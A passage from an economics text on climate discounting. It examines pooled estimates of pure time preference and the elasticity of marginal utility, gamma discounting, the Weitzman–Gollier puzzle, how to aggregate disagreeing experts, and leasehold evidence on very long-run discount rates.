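He seems to have halved the survey effects too. His simple sums for δ and η together are $8 for the economists and $25 for the philosophers. Half of the original δ effects would be $10.50 and $28, so η would lower the cost by about $3 in each case. That fits the two surveys, whose average η is close to the literature's. If the δ effects were $21 and $56, η would have to lower the cost by $13 and $31, which is too much for such a small difference in η.

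Tol then reports joint effects of $29 and $49 for the surveys, and attributes the difference from the simple sums to the correlation between δ and η. But in a linear formula, the joint effect must equal the sum of the separate effects if both calculations use the same estimates and respondents. Correlation changes only how uncertain the joint effect is. The samples may have differed, since some experts answered only one of the two questions. Tol's code, which is on GitHub, could be used to check this.

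In his last step, he pools all the sources, including a separate meta-analysis of climate damage, and gives more weight to those with narrower confidence intervals. Pooling raises the median by $29, nearly the same increase as the survey of economists produces on its own. But by his formula, a source has a narrow interval when its answers are close to the assumptions in the carbon literature. A source that matched those assumptions exactly would have an interval of zero width and receive all the weight. The method therefore favours the source closest to the literature, which may not be the most reliable one.

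### Which survey of economists?

Tol cites Drupp, Nesje and Schmidt (2022), *Pricing Carbon*, for the economists' views. They asked more than 400 experts which carbon price they would recommend, and covered discounting only as a possible influence on the answers. The questions listed in their *Online Appendix to “Pricing Carbon”* include one that offers five ranges for the weight on people's utility in 2070, but none about η. Tol's figures for η must come from somewhere else, most likely the 2014 survey of economists, which he and his co-authors had used in earlier work.

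The source of his figures for δ is less clear, but this matters little, because the two surveys agree fairly well. If the weight on utility fifty years ahead is w, then δ = −ln(w)/50, and the five ranges convert as follows:

| Weight on utility in 2070 | Implied δ | Share of 425 experts |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 21% |
| 80% to under 100% | above 0% to 0.4% | 24% |
| 60% to under 80% | 0.4% to 1.0% | 19% |
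| 40% to under 60% | 1.0% to 1.8% | 22% |
| under 40% | above 1.8% | 14% |

The median expert is in the middle row, with a δ between 0.4% and 1.0%. In the 2014 survey, the median was 0.5%, and about a quarter of the economists chose zero. Answers were similar in the two surveys, although one had a larger group and a simpler way of asking.

The newer survey also casts doubt on feeding experts' parameters into a model and treating the result as their view of carbon costs, as every exercise of this kind does. Experts with a higher δ did recommend lower carbon prices, but the prices were far less sensitive to δ than standard climate models imply. The median recommendation for 2020 was $40 per tonne of carbon dioxide, whereas the median parameters from the 2014 survey gave $227 in the DICE runs by Nesje and colleagues. Although the two groups of experts were different, and some respondents may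 have lowered their price for political reasons, an expert's δ is a poor guide to the carbon price that the expert would recommend.

### Recalculating the comparison

Only averages matter in Tol's formula, so anyone can redo the comparison with the published averages and his slopes at the median. The table shows the result, with 1.5% and 1.3 as the literature's δ and η and the effects rounded to the nearest $5.

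| Source | δ | η | Effect of δ | Effect of η |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists, 2014 survey | 1.1% | 1.35 | +$25 | −$5 |
| Philosophers | 0.9% | 1.4 | +$40 | −$10 |
| Behaviour, before correction | 80% | 2 | cost falls towards zero | −$55 |
| Behaviour, corrected (EIS of asset holders) | 33% | 2.9 | cost falls towards zero | −$120 |

The surveys still imply that carbon costs should be higher than the literature reports, but only by about $20 to $30 per tonne of carbon, or $5 to $8 per tonne of carbon dioxide. This difference is sensitive to the literature's average δ. If that average were 1.3% instead of 1.5%, the difference would be $13 smaller, and there would be almost no case for a correction based on the economists.

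The two meta-analyses no longer offset each other in their effect on the carbon cost. Private impatience and a high η both lower it, so the gap between the surveys and measured behaviour is much wider than in Tol's results. Even the EIS evidence alone gives a median $75 to $150 lower than the experts' answers do. This result depends on accepting household saving as evidence about η.

### Why averages are not enough

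The recalculation still assumes that every percentage point of δ has the same effect. A climate model shows otherwise. Dong and colleagues ran a simple one, a version of Tol's FUND model, with parameters from well-known sources:

| Parameters | δ | η | Cost per tonne of carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | $48.80 |
| A 2% discount rate, split between δ and η | 0.3% | 1.3 | $30.90 |
| Nordhaus, 2014 | 1.5% | 1.5 | $15.80 |
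| Nordhaus, 1992 | 3% | 1 | $15.40 |
| Weitzman, 2007 | 2% | 2 | $8.80 |

In the climate model, going from the first row to the second lowers the cost by $18, and going from Nordhaus's 2014 values to Weitzman's lowers it by $7. In Tol's linear formula, the first change affects the cost by $36 and the second by $71, so the second effect is about twice the first instead of less than half. Small differences matter most when the discount rate is already low, as it is for most of the experts' answers.

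The effect of δ also varies between models. Cutting δ from 3% to 0.1% with η held at 1 roughly tripled the carbon cost in this version of FUND, but multiplied it by nine in Nordhaus's 2006 runs of DICE. One likely reason is that FUND assumes societies become less vulnerable to climate change as they grow richer, so less of the damage lies in the distant future.

Dong and colleagues then compared experts with the general public, using survey data from 76 countries. The median country's preferences gave a carbon cost of about $10, compared with $24 for the median expert. But they scaled the survey scores for patience and risk-taking so that the 5th and 95th percentiles matched those of the experts' answers. The comparison can therefore show that more countries lie towards the impatient end of that range, but not whether the public as a whole is more impatient than the experts.

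Their results also show why the spread of opinions matters. They got $12.20 when they calculated a cost for each country and averaged the results by population, but $9.30 when they averaged the preferences first and ran the model once. The first figure is higher because patient countries raise it by more than impatient ones lower it, an effect that is lost when the preferences are averaged first.

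## Combining disagreeing answers into one discount rate

A government that consults many experts still has to settle on one discount rate for each future date. Averaging the rates they recommend gives a lower present value than averaging the present values those rates imply, because each extra percentage point on the rate lowers a present value by less than the point before it. The difference between the two methods becomes very large over centuries.

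### Averaging rates and averaging discount factors

Suppose two equally credible economists recommend 1% and 4%. The average is 2.5%, at which £1 million a century away is worth about £82,000. (This section uses continuous compounding, so its figures differ slightly from some earlier tables.) The government could instead value the benefit at each rate, which gives £368,000 and £18,000, and average those to get £193,000. The certainty-equivalent rate is the single rate that produces this second answer:

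R(t) = −(1/t) × ln[½ exp(−0.01t) + ½ exp(−0.04t)]

| Years ahead | £1 million at 1% | £1 million at 4% | Average of the two | Certainty-equivalent rate | £1 million at 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | £741,000 | £301,000 | £521,000 | 2.17% | £472,000 |
| 100 | £368,000 | £18,300 | £193,000 | 1.64% | £82,100 |
| 300 | £49,800 | £6 | £24,900 | 1.23% | £553 |
| 500 | £6,740 | under 1p | £3,370 | 1.14% | £4 |

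After a century, the 1% recommendation accounts for 95% of the average discount factor, and after three centuries for practically all of it. From then on, the average is about half the discount factor at 1%. Halving the factor adds ln(2)/t to the yearly rate over t years, which is 0.23 percentage points over 300 years and 0.14 over 500. The certainty-equivalent rate therefore tends to 1%. This decline comes entirely from averaging the discount factors, as neither economist recommended a declining rate.

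### Weitzman's 2,160 answers

Weitzman (2001), in *Gamma Discounting*, applied this reasoning to a large survey. He emailed PhD economists to ask what real interest rate they would use for projects to limit climate change. The 2,160 answers ran from −3% to 27%. Dong-Xuan and Bich (2024), in *Dynamic choices, temporal invariance and variational discounting*, give the mean as 3.96% and the standard deviation as 2.94%.

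Weitzman noticed that the answers followed a gamma distribution, a lopsided curve that starts at zero and has a long tail of high values. Its shape depends on two numbers, α and β, and its mean is α/β. Averaging the discount factors over the whole curve gives

R(t) = (α/t) × ln(1 + t/β)

Freeman and Groom (2014), in *Positively gamma discounting*, fitted the curve to the positive answers and found α = 2.54 and β = 63.08.

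| Years ahead | Gamma rate | £1 million at the gamma rate | £1 million at a constant 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00% | £961,000 | £961,000 |
| 30 | 3.29% | £372,000 | £301,000 |
| 100 | 2.41% | £89,600 | £18,300 |
| 400 | 1.27% | £6,300 | 11p |

The result had a large effect on policy. By 2014 Britain, France, Norway and Denmark all recommended rates that decline with the horizon.

The far end of the schedule depends on the lowest answers, and the curve handles them in a debatable way. It excludes negative rates. If Weitzman had averaged the raw answers, one reply of −3% among the 2,160 would have been enough to make £1 million in 256 years worth as much as £1 million today. The curve also extends down to zero, so the discount rate it produces eventually falls to zero. With a finite list of answers, the rate falls only to the lowest one on the list (Brody and Hughston, 2018, *Social Discounting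 and the Long Rate of Interest*).

Even the fitting method changes the discount rate. A gamma curve with the mean and standard deviation of all the answers gives 1.03% at 400 years instead of 1.27%, which makes the benefit worth about £16,000 instead of £6,300.

### Forecasts or values?

Freeman and Groom's main objection was that nobody knows how the respondents interpreted the question. Respondents may have forecast market returns, because the question used the words "interest rate", or made an ethical judgement, because it mentioned climate change. The right way to combine their answers depends on which they did.

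Suppose 500 economists answer 1% and 500 answer 4%. If they are stating their values, asking a thousand more people will only measure the disagreement more accurately. The government can average the discount factors, which gives a rate of 1.64% at 100 years, as before.

If they are all forecasting the same future interest rate, one number will turn out to be right, and every extra forecast helps to locate it. When the forecasters are unbiased and make independent errors, the rate is

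R(t) = r̄ − ½ (σ²/n) t

where r̄ is the average forecast, σ is the standard deviation of the forecasts and n is the number of forecasters. Here σ is 1.5 percentage points, so with a thousand forecasters the correction at 100 years is about a thousandth of a point. The rate stays at 2.5%, and £1 million in 300 years is worth £553 instead of £24,900.

Economists read the same journals, so their errors are not independent. Freeman and Groom therefore treated the 2,160 answers as equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. They had to guess that number, because Weitzman had not asked people how they reached their answers. At 400 years, the discount rate is 32% of the short-term rate under gamma discounting, but 72% of it, or about 2.9%, even with only 12 independent forecasters.

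| | Answers as values (gamma discounting) | Answers as forecasts (12 independent) |
|---|---|---|
| Damage from one more ton of carbon | $15.93 | $5.35 |
| Benefits of the London–Birmingham high-speed railway | £21.0 billion | £12.9 billion |
| Cost of dismantling Britain's old nuclear plants | £45.0 billion | £37.6 billion |
| The same cost, 50 years later | £13.4 billion | £4.9 billion |

The forecasting formula probably makes the discount rate decline too little over long horizons, because it treats forecasters' errors as independent. Nobody can foresee the wars and inventions of the next three centuries, so all the forecasters will miss them, and polling more people does not shrink an error that everyone shares. If the answers formed two tight clusters at 1% and 4%, that would also be more likely to reflect two rival methods, one of which may be wrong, than a thousand independent errors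 around 2.5%.

Most real answers involve both kinds of disagreement. When an economist builds a rate from δ + ηg, δ and η are value judgments, at least on the prescriptive reading, but g is a forecast. Freeman and Groom therefore recommend treating the parts separately, which again makes the schedule flatter. The parts can be separated in the 2014 survey of economists but not in Weitzman's.

### The Weitzman–Gollier puzzle

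In 2004 the economist Christian Gollier raised another difficulty for Weitzman's method by showing that a very similar argument leads to the opposite conclusion. Suppose capital will return either 1% or 4% a year for ever, with equal probability, and everyone will learn which rate applies just after the government decides whether to fund a project. The project costs £100,000 now and is certain to pay £1 million in a century.

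Weitzman would convert the £1 million into today's money at each rate and average the results. That gives £193,000, so the project passes. Gollier would instead calculate what the £100,000 would grow to if the government invested it elsewhere. At 1% it becomes £272,000 and at 4% it becomes £5.46 million, an average of £2.87 million, so the project fails. His method implies a discount rate of 3.36% at 100 years, which rises towards 4% as the horizon lengthens.

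Gollier and Weitzman jointly resolved the puzzle in *How Should the Distant Future Be Discounted when Discount Rates are Uncertain?* (2009). Both calculations had added up pounds from rich and poor futures as if they were worth the same. With logarithmic utility (η = 1), people consume the same amount today whichever return they face, so a pound today is worth the same in both cases and Weitzman's average needs no correction. But after a century, people in the 4% world consume 20 times as much as people in the 1% world, so an extra pound is worth a twentieth as much to them.

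Gollier's average has to allow for this. Weighting each outcome by the value of a pound in it changes the odds from 50:50 to about 95:5 in favour of the 1% world. The average growth factor is then

0.953 × exp(1) + 0.047 × exp(4) ≈ 5.18

and £1 million divided by 5.18 is £193,000, exactly Weitzman's figure.

With other values of η, both methods need a correction, but they still agree, and the rate still falls towards the lowest possible one. For example, if η is 2 and δ is 0.5%, people who learn that the return is 4% will immediately spend about three times as much as people who learn that it is 1%. A pound today is worth about nine times as much in the 1% world as in the 4% world, and the correction lowers the rate at 100 years from 1.64% to 1.10%. Weitzman (2009), in *Risk-Adjusted Gamma Discounting*, attributes this stronger decline to a "fear factor", people's aversion to the risk of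 a permanently poor economy.

Traeger (2012), in *What's the Rate?*, objects to this solution because adjusting the probabilities differently at each date can justify almost any schedule. He thinks the two formulas describe different things. A safe payment is more attractive in an uncertain economy because it is worth most if growth turns out badly, so its discount rate falls with the horizon. If the project's own return is uncertain, the growth rate of its average payoff rises over time, because the high outcome makes up a growing share of that average. Gollier's 3.36% is the safe return that would match such a project over a century. Both effects favour long-term investment.

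The case for a declining rate is therefore good where uncertainty about returns is permanent. If returns fluctuated around a known average, good and bad decades would largely cancel out. The exact schedule is much less certain. Gollier's *Gamma discounters are short-termist* later showed that no standard social preference supports Weitzman's rule in general, so its exact fit with logarithmic utility is a special case.

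### When people disagree about δ

The puzzle concerned uncertainty about a fact, the return on capital, whereas disagreement about δ is about values. Heal and Millner (2014), in *Agreeing to disagree on climate policy*, compare it to disagreement about the death penalty and argue that economists should combine the different views instead of choosing one.

They imagine a group whose members have different values of δ but share the same η. A planner divides the group's consumption between them efficiently, which means that nobody could gain without someone else losing. Impatient members take more of their share early and patient members take more of it later. The group as a whole then behaves as if it had a single δ that changes over time:

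δ*(t) = Σ δᵢ (wᵢ exp(−δᵢt))^(1/η) / Σ (wᵢ exp(−δᵢt))^(1/η)

where wᵢ is the share of the group with the rate δᵢ. Heal and Millner applied the formula to an equal split between Stern's δ of 0.1% and the 1.5% that Nordhaus used in his later work. The table shows the yearly rate that applies at each date.

| Year | η = 1 | η = 2 | η = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80% | 0.80% | 0.80% |
| 100 | 0.38% | 0.56% | 0.64% |
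| 300 | 0.12% | 0.25% | 0.38% |
| 500 | 0.10% | 0.14% | 0.22% |

In every column the group's δ falls towards Stern's, but more slowly when η is higher. People with a high η dislike uneven consumption, so the impatient members give up less of their later share and keep more influence. How a group should settle its disagreement over δ therefore depends partly on η, which is also disputed.

Heal and Millner put these rates into a version of DICE, and the resulting social cost of carbon fell between Stern's and Nordhaus's at every η they tried. The compromise is attractive because each side gives up little by its own standards. At a δ of 1.5%, welfare 500 years away counts for less than a thousandth of welfare today, so an impatient person loses little by deferring to more patient people about the year 2500.

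But the model describes people dividing up their own consumption. With η at 1, the impatient half of the group receives 1.5% of all consumption by year 300. An economist who recommends a δ of 1.5% for public policy is not asking to consume more now and less later. If that economist chose 1.5% to protect the present generation from excessive saving, accepting a lower rate for the far future is a significant concession, because it would again require the present generation to save heavily.

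### Plans that later planners abandon

Averaging also creates conflict between planners at different dates. Suppose a planner gives equal weight to δ values of 0.1% and 1.5%, and can either restore 100 lakes in a century or 130 lakes in 150 years. Averaging the two discount factors on welfare gives scores of 56 and 63, so the planner chooses the 130 lakes. A century later, a new planner applies the same rule. The 100 lakes are now available at once and score 100, while the 130 lakes are 50 years away and score 93. The new planner switches to the 100 lakes, although nobody's values have changed and there is no new information.

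Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, proved that if people differ at all in their patience, every efficient way of combining their preferences is inconsistent over time unless one person dictates the outcome. In their laboratory experiments, three quarters of the participants who chose for a group showed present bias, and fewer than 2% were consistent over time.

Millner and Heal (2021), in *Choosing the Future*, point out that the proof assumes planners use the same weights at every date. The conflict disappears if the weight on each view shrinks at that view's own δ. In the example, the impatient view would start with 50% of the weight and have 20% after a century, and the new planner would keep to the 130 lakes. This makes sense for a fixed group of people who made a bargain at the start. It is harder to see why people born a century later should give a view less weight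 because their ancestors gave it more. Millner and Heal conclude that successive generations need not be consistent with each other, much as Mogensen argued about societies in general.

Inconsistency does little harm for a small project, since each government can apply its own rates, but when setting a policy as large as national saving, each government has to anticipate what later ones will undo. Millner and Heal modelled this as a series of committees with logarithmic utility. They found that if each committee gives equal weight to δ values of 0.1% and 1.5%, the economy follows the path that a single planner with a constant δ of 0.19% would choose.

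They also considered voting. If each committee votes only on current consumption and expects later committees to do the same, the result is the path the median member prefers. The median δ stays the same at every horizon, so the most patient member never comes to determine the rate. A majority always prefers this path to the one committees reach by averaging.

### Planners who may change their minds

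Millner (2020), in *Nondogmatic Social Discounting*, tries to reduce the disagreement instead of averaging the answers. Each planner keeps a personal view but admits that it may change, and so gives some weight to the views they might hold later. Millner proves that all such planners agree on the discount rate for the very distant future, however much they disagree about the next few decades.

*Non-paternalistic social discounting*, an earlier version of the paper, uses an example with two planners to explain why. Each cares about welfare this year and about next year's overall judgement, which mixes the two planners' views. Next year's judgement depends in the same way on the following year's. A planner's concern for welfare 200 years from now has therefore passed through 200 rounds of mixing, so the planner's initial view hardly affects it.

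The long-run δ the planners agree on is usually a compromise between their starting values. If they start at 0.1% and 1.5% and each has a 2.5% chance of switching every year, or about once in 40 years, the common long-run δ is 0.71%. If each switches once in a thousand years on average, it is 0.19%. It approaches the more patient planner's 0.1% only as the chance of switching approaches zero.

The method does not produce a similar compromise on η. When consumption grows forever, the lowest η in the group still determines the long-run wealth effect, and when consumption shrinks forever, the highest does.

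People who are open to correction have good reason to listen to other views, but it doesn't follow that they should give weight now to views they might adopt later. A woman who expects to become more selfish with age has no reason to act selfishly now. Similarly, someone who regards a positive δ as a prejudice could say that the chance of adopting one later is no reason to give it weight now.

### Should the most patient view decide?

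The most patient view governs the distant future under particular conditions. The disagreement has to persist, every view has to keep a fixed share of the weight, and the planner has to average discount factors instead of taking a median or a vote. The horizon also has to be long enough. If the lower of two rates has the weight p, it accounts for half of the average after

t = ln((1 − p)/p) / (difference between the rates)

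Suppose some experts favor a discount rate of 1%, the rest favor 4%, and their discount factors are averaged. With continuous discounting, the 1% view contributes half of the present value of a benefit 73 years away if it has 10% of the weight, or 153 years away if it has 1% of the weight. Its share grows for later benefits, so a small minority can largely determine the present value of a benefit three centuries away.

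Tangren Feng and Shaowei Ke argued in 2018 that a planner should also count the preferences of later generations, who care fully about their own time. Millner and Heal explain that if such a planner is also consistent and people's utility functions differ enough, the planner's δ must be lower than anyone's in the group.

A practical objection is that the lowest answer may be a mistake. One economist in the 2014 survey gave an η of zero after misreading the question. If the other 172 had all answered 1 and consumption grew at 2% a year, averaging would give that answer as much weight as all the others combined after about 257 years. Respondents who want more done for the future would also have reason to exaggerate, since one very low answer can outweigh hundreds of moderate ones.

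Equal weights are not neutral either, because they favour the patient view from the start. A steady stream of welfare is worth 1,000 times its annual value at a δ of 0.1% but only 67 times at 1.5%, so the patient view dominates when the two totals are added. Millner and Heal therefore weight each view in proportion to its δ in one of their calculations. In the example, that gives the patient view only 6% of the weight, and welfare 500 years away counts for 4% of welfare today instead of 30%. The discount rate eventually tends to 0.1% under both weightings, but they give different results for every date that a government is likely to consider.

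Caution can favour either a high or a low discount rate, depending on the project. Dong-Xuan and Bich propose a rule under which a planner considers many discount rates and judges a project by the least favourable, with a penalty that keeps implausible rates from deciding the outcome. The least favourable rate is high for a sea wall, which costs money now and helps later, and low for a power station that leaves dangerous waste, so a cautious planner may reject both.

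Averaging discount factors is a reasonable way to treat lasting disagreement about values, since it gives each view the most influence where its supporters care most. But it should not be extended to arbitrarily long horizons, where the result depends on one or two extreme answers. A planner who uses this method should first check those answers, then report how much the result depends on the weight given to each answer.

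### Can a survey and a meta-analysis be pooled?

All these methods assume that the answers are to the same question. But the surveys asked what δ and η a government should use, while the meta-analyses pooled measurements of what people do with their own money.

Pooling them anyway gives strange results. Suppose a planner gives equal weight to the economists' median δ of 0.5% and the 33% from experiments on private impatience. Averaging the rates gives about 17%, at which welfare a century away counts for practically nothing. Averaging the discount factors makes it count for 30% as much as welfare today, half its weight at 0.5%. The size of the measured impatience doesn't affect this second result, which would be the same if the experiments had found 15% or 80%.

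For η the numbers are closer, but the method still matters. Take the economists' median of 1 and the value of 2.9 from asset holders' EIS, with δ at zero and growth at 2%:

| What the planner averages | Resulting rate at 100 years | £1 million in a century |
|---|---|---|
| The two values of η | 3.9% | £20,200 |
| The two values of the EIS | 3.0% | £51,100 |
| The two discount factors | 2.7% | £69,200 |

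Statisticians usually combine disagreeing estimates by giving more weight to the more precise ones. But a standard error shows how precisely a study measured a quantity, not whether that quantity is relevant. A very precise estimate of how households respond to interest rates would outweigh the survey, even though it doesn't measure how much a pound should count for a richer generation. Some of the economists surveyed had also taken their η from studies of behaviour, so pooling would count that evidence twice.

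It is better to settle the facts before the values. A planner who thinks η should reflect how households shift their own consumption over time should use the best corrected estimate of the EIS, without averaging it with other economists' guesses. A planner who thinks η should express aversion to inequality between generations can ignore the EIS and look at evidence on distribution. Heal and Millner similarly treat η as partly estimable from data and δ as an ethical judgement. Once each view has well-founded numbers, a government can average the resulting discount factors. The weights represent the government's confidence in each view of what discounting is for, and no survey or meta-analysis can supply them.

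## What the disagreement does to values centuries ahead

The surveys and the evidence on saving imply quite different present values for a sum one century away. Over three or five centuries, the choice between them determines whether the sum has any significant present value. The table shows what £1 million received in the future is worth today if consumption per person grows by 1.5% a year. Dividing an entry by a million gives the discount factor.

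The survey figures come from the economists whom Drupp and colleagues questioned in 2014. The last row takes η from the middle of Havranek's corrected range for households that own assets, an EIS of 0.35. It keeps δ at the survey median, so it differs from the first row only in η. (This section uses continuous compounding.)

| Parameters | δ | η | Rate | 100 years | 200 years | 300 years | 500 years |
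|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey medians | 0.5% | 1 | 2.0% | £135,000 | £18,300 | £2,480 | £45 |
| Survey means | 1.1% | 1.35 | 3.1% | £43,900 | £1,930 | £85 | 16p |
| EIS evidence | 0.5% | 2.86 | 4.8% | £8,350 | £70 | 58p | under 1p |

A benefit one century away is worth 16 times as much under the survey medians as under the EIS evidence. The ratio grows to about 4,300 after three centuries and to over a million after five. A planner who takes η from the EIS evidence gives a benefit 209 years away the same weight that a planner using the survey medians gives to one 500 years away.

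Because δ and ηg add up to the discount rate, their effects on the discount factor multiply. That makes it easy to split any gap between two sets of parameters:

ratio of discount factors = exp(Δδ × t) × exp(Δη × g × t)

The present value of a benefit 300 years away is 29 times as high under the survey medians as under the means. The difference in δ accounts for a factor of 6.0 and the difference in η for a factor of 4.8. The 4,300-fold gap between the medians and the EIS evidence comes entirely from η. Raising δ alone from 0.5% to 3.3% would produce the same gap.

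Rejecting pure time preference (δ) does little to raise the present value of distant monetary benefits if η is estimated from household saving. With growth of 1.5% a year, δ = 0 and η = 2.86 give a discount rate of 4.3%, while Nordhaus's 2006 starting values, δ = 3% and η = 1, give 4.5%.

The table leaves out the 33% rate from experiments on private impatience, which makes any sum a century away practically worthless.

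### If growth slows or stops

At 1.5% a year, consumption per person rises 90-fold in 300 years and 1,800-fold in 500. An extra pound is worth 1/90 as much to someone 90 times richer if η is 1, and about 1/380,000 as much if η is 2.86. The EIS estimates describe households that shift a few per cent of their spending from one year to another, so applying them to a 90-fold difference in consumption means extrapolating far beyond the data. If η falls as people get richer, as it does when everyone has to pay for necessities first, the last row of the table is far too low.

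Growth may not last. Tarsney objects in *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?* that discounting uses time as a proxy for growth, and that time is a poor proxy over such long horizons. Most of the specialists Freeman and Groom surveyed for the British Treasury also expected growth to slow over the next century. The next table keeps the horizon at 300 years and varies the growth rate.

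| Growth per year | Survey medians | Survey means | EIS evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | £553 | £11 | under 1p |
| 1.5% | £2,480 | £85 | 58p |
| 1% | £11,100 | £643 | £42 |
| 0.5% | £49,800 | £4,870 | £3,070 |
| 0% | £223,000 | £36,900 | £223,000 |
| −0.25% | £472,000 | £102,000 | £1.9 million |

At zero growth only δ matters, so the medians and the EIS evidence give the same value, and the survey means give a lower one. Future benefits are worth more under the EIS evidence than under the survey means whenever growth is below 0.4% a year. If consumption shrinks by 0.25% a year, people in 300 years will consume about half as much as we do. With η at 2.86, £1 million for them is worth £1.9 million to us, even after discounting for δ.

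Average growth also hides differences in wealth between people. Greaves points out that a higher η gives more weight to future regions where people are poorer than those who pay for climate policy today, which can reverse its usual effect of lowering the value of future benefits. Suppose a policy prevents £1 million of damage a century from now. Nine tenths of the damage would fall on people 4.5 times as rich as today's payers, and one tenth on people half as rich. With δ at 0.5%, the policy is worth £243,000 if η is 1 and £447,000 if η is 2.86. If all the beneficiaries were 4.5 times as rich, the figures would be £135,000 and £8,350.

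### Precaution

A cautious planner also lowers the discount rate to allow for uncertain growth. Freeman and Groom write the corrected rate for a certain benefit as

r = δ + ηm − ½η²s²

where m is the average yearly growth in the logarithm of consumption and s is its standard deviation. (The last term looks different from the earlier version because m is ½s² lower than the ordinary average growth rate.) They estimate s at 2.8% from British data for 1948 to 2024. With η at 2, the last term is only 0.16 percentage points. With η at 2.86, it is 0.32 points, which raises the value of £1 million in 300 years from 58p to £1.52.

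The correction becomes much larger if low growth persists. Freeman and Groom imagine an economy in which consumption either grows by 4.8% or shrinks by 0.8% a year, with equal probability. With δ = 0.5% and η = 1, if the growth rate is drawn again every year, the discount rate is about 2.5% and £1 million in a century is worth £85,000 today. If it is drawn once for the whole century, the discount rate falls to 0.4% and the value rises to £677,000.

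Even a small chance of permanent stagnation can close most of the gap between the surveys and the EIS evidence. Suppose a planner gives a 99% probability to growth of 1.5% for the next 300 years and a 1% probability to no growth at all. Averaging the present values in the two cases gives:

- survey medians: 0.99 × £2,480 + 0.01 × £223,000 ≈ £4,690
- EIS evidence: 0.99 × £0.58 + 0.01 × £223,000 ≈ £2,230

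The gap shrinks from 4,300-fold to about twofold. With the higher η, almost all the value comes from the unlikely case in which growth stops, so the result holds only for a benefit that would still arrive in that case. An investment in a new industry that would fail if the economy stagnated would still be worth only about 58p.

Historical data can hardly show whether 1% is the right probability. In Freeman and Groom's British figures, growth in one year barely predicts growth in the next (the correlation is 0.12, not statistically significant). They also fitted several models to consumption since 1830 and found that ordinary persistence barely lowers the discount rate at long horizons. The rate falls substantially only if one treats past swings in growth as evidence that the economy could move to a different long-run path, a judgement that two centuries of data cannot settle.

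Rare disasters lower the rate in a different way. In another of Freeman and Groom's examples, consumption normally grows by 2% a year, but there is a 2% chance that in ten years it will be about 39% below today's level. With η at 1, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Without a disaster, people are richer in ten years, and an extra pound is worth 0.822 of a pound today.
2. After a disaster, they are poorer, and an extra pound is worth 1.649.
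3. The average is 0.98 × 0.822 + 0.02 × 1.649 = 0.8385.
4. The yearly rate that gives this factor is −ln(0.8385)/10, or 1.76%. Adding δ of 0.5% gives 2.26%, compared with 2.46% if there were no risk of disaster.

With η at 2.86, the same risk lowers the rate from 5.9% to 4.7%. If every decade carries this risk and the economy never makes up its losses, these rates also apply over 300 years. The present value of £1 million in 300 years then rises from 2p to 68p with the higher η, and from about £620 to £1,130 with η at 1. The two values still differ by a factor of about 1,700, because growth resumes after each disaster and people will probably still be much richer in 300 years. If the economy recovers its losses, as it largely did after Covid, the rate falls less.

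The discount rate also depends on when a project's benefits arrive. In the same example with η at 1, Freeman and Groom calculate a rate of 1.65% for a project that yields five times its normal benefit in a disaster, and 3.01% for one that makes a large loss.

### What house buyers pay for the distant future

Financial markets offer little evidence on such horizons because few assets make a payment in a hundred years that investors can price separately. Housing is an exception in England and Wales and in Singapore, where people can buy a home outright (a freehold) or buy a lease that typically starts at between 99 and 999 years. Leaseholders pay nearly the whole price upfront, and the home returns to the freeholder when the lease ends. The price difference between a freehold and a leasehold on otherwise identical homes is therefore what buyers pay to own the home after the lease would have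 expired.

Giglio, Maggiori and Stroebel (2014), in *Very Long-Run Discount Rates*, compared sale prices in both markets while controlling for location, size and other features. Leases with about 100 years left sold for 10–15% less than freeholds, and leases with 125 to 150 years left for 5–8% less. Above 700 years there was no difference. If rents grow at a steady rate, the price gap for a lease of T years is

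gap = exp(−(r − growth of rents) × T)

A gap of 15% at 100 years means that the discount rate r exceeds the growth of rents by 1.9 percentage points. Giglio and colleagues put that growth at about 0.7% a year, so r is about 2.6%. Yet housing as a whole returns at least 6.5% a year, and discounting at 6.5% would make the gap only 0.3%. Buyers must therefore discount distant rents at a much lower rate than near ones.

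For a 100-year lease and consumption growth of 1.5%, the formula predicts a gap of 27% with the survey medians, 9% with the survey means and under 2% with the EIS evidence. The observed 10–15% is much closer to the surveys. Allowing for risk makes the EIS evidence fit even worse. Rents tend to fall when the economy does badly, so part of the 2.6% is compensation for risk, and the rate for a safe benefit must be lower.

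The 2.6% is open to doubt. Silva and Szumilo (2026), in *Rates of discount past*, repeated the British part of the study with public records. They found the same basic pattern, but it disappeared when they controlled for the lease's original length or compared homes in the same building. These checks had made no difference in the original study. Homes with shorter leases may therefore be cheaper partly because they are in less attractive buildings, although Giglio and colleagues found no difference in rents.

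Other studies of British leases support a rate that declines with the horizon, though not necessarily at the same level. Bracke (2017), in *The Time Value of Housing*, used older sales and found a rate, net of rental growth, of around 3% at 100 years, which implies a price gap of 5%. Lai and Milcheva (2022), in *Long-run Discount Rates*, compared repeat sales of the same homes and also found declining rates.

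Even a perfect estimate of the market return would not determine δ and η separately, because the return gives only the sum δ + ηg. Buyers also don't have to care about the people who will live in the house in 2150. A buyer who plans to sell in ten years only has to guess what the next buyer will pay, and the next buyer is in the same position.

Lease prices also provide little evidence about the later columns of the first table. At a net rate of 1.9%, a 300-year lease would sell for only 0.3% less than a freehold, a gap too small to measure reliably. Applying the lease evidence to climate policy is harder still because cutting emissions carries different risks from owning a flat. *Climate Change and Long-Run Discount Rates*, by Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues, makes the appropriate rate depend on the riskiness of the investment as well as its horizon. The leasehold evidence is best used as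 a reason to doubt that a constant rate of 5% or 6% describes how markets value the next century.

### Lives, welfare and survival

The values so far are for money. Only δ applies to benefits already measured in welfare, because the wealth effect is no reason to give less weight to a rich person's life or a year without pain.

At the full discount rate from the survey medians, one life today counts as much as 400 lives 300 years from now. At the rate from the EIS evidence, it counts as much as 1.7 million. If only pure time preference (δ) applies, at 0.5%, it counts as much as 4.5.

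Governments often put a price on saving a life, which brings η back in. If saving a life adds the same welfare w at any date, its price in consumption is

w / U′(c) = w × c^η

As consumption grows at g, this price rises at ηg a year. Discounting it at δ + ηg cancels that growth and leaves a net discount rate of δ, so the two methods agree. But an analyst who holds the price at, say, £2 million for the next three centuries and discounts it at δ + ηg is discounting future people's lives at the rate meant for money.

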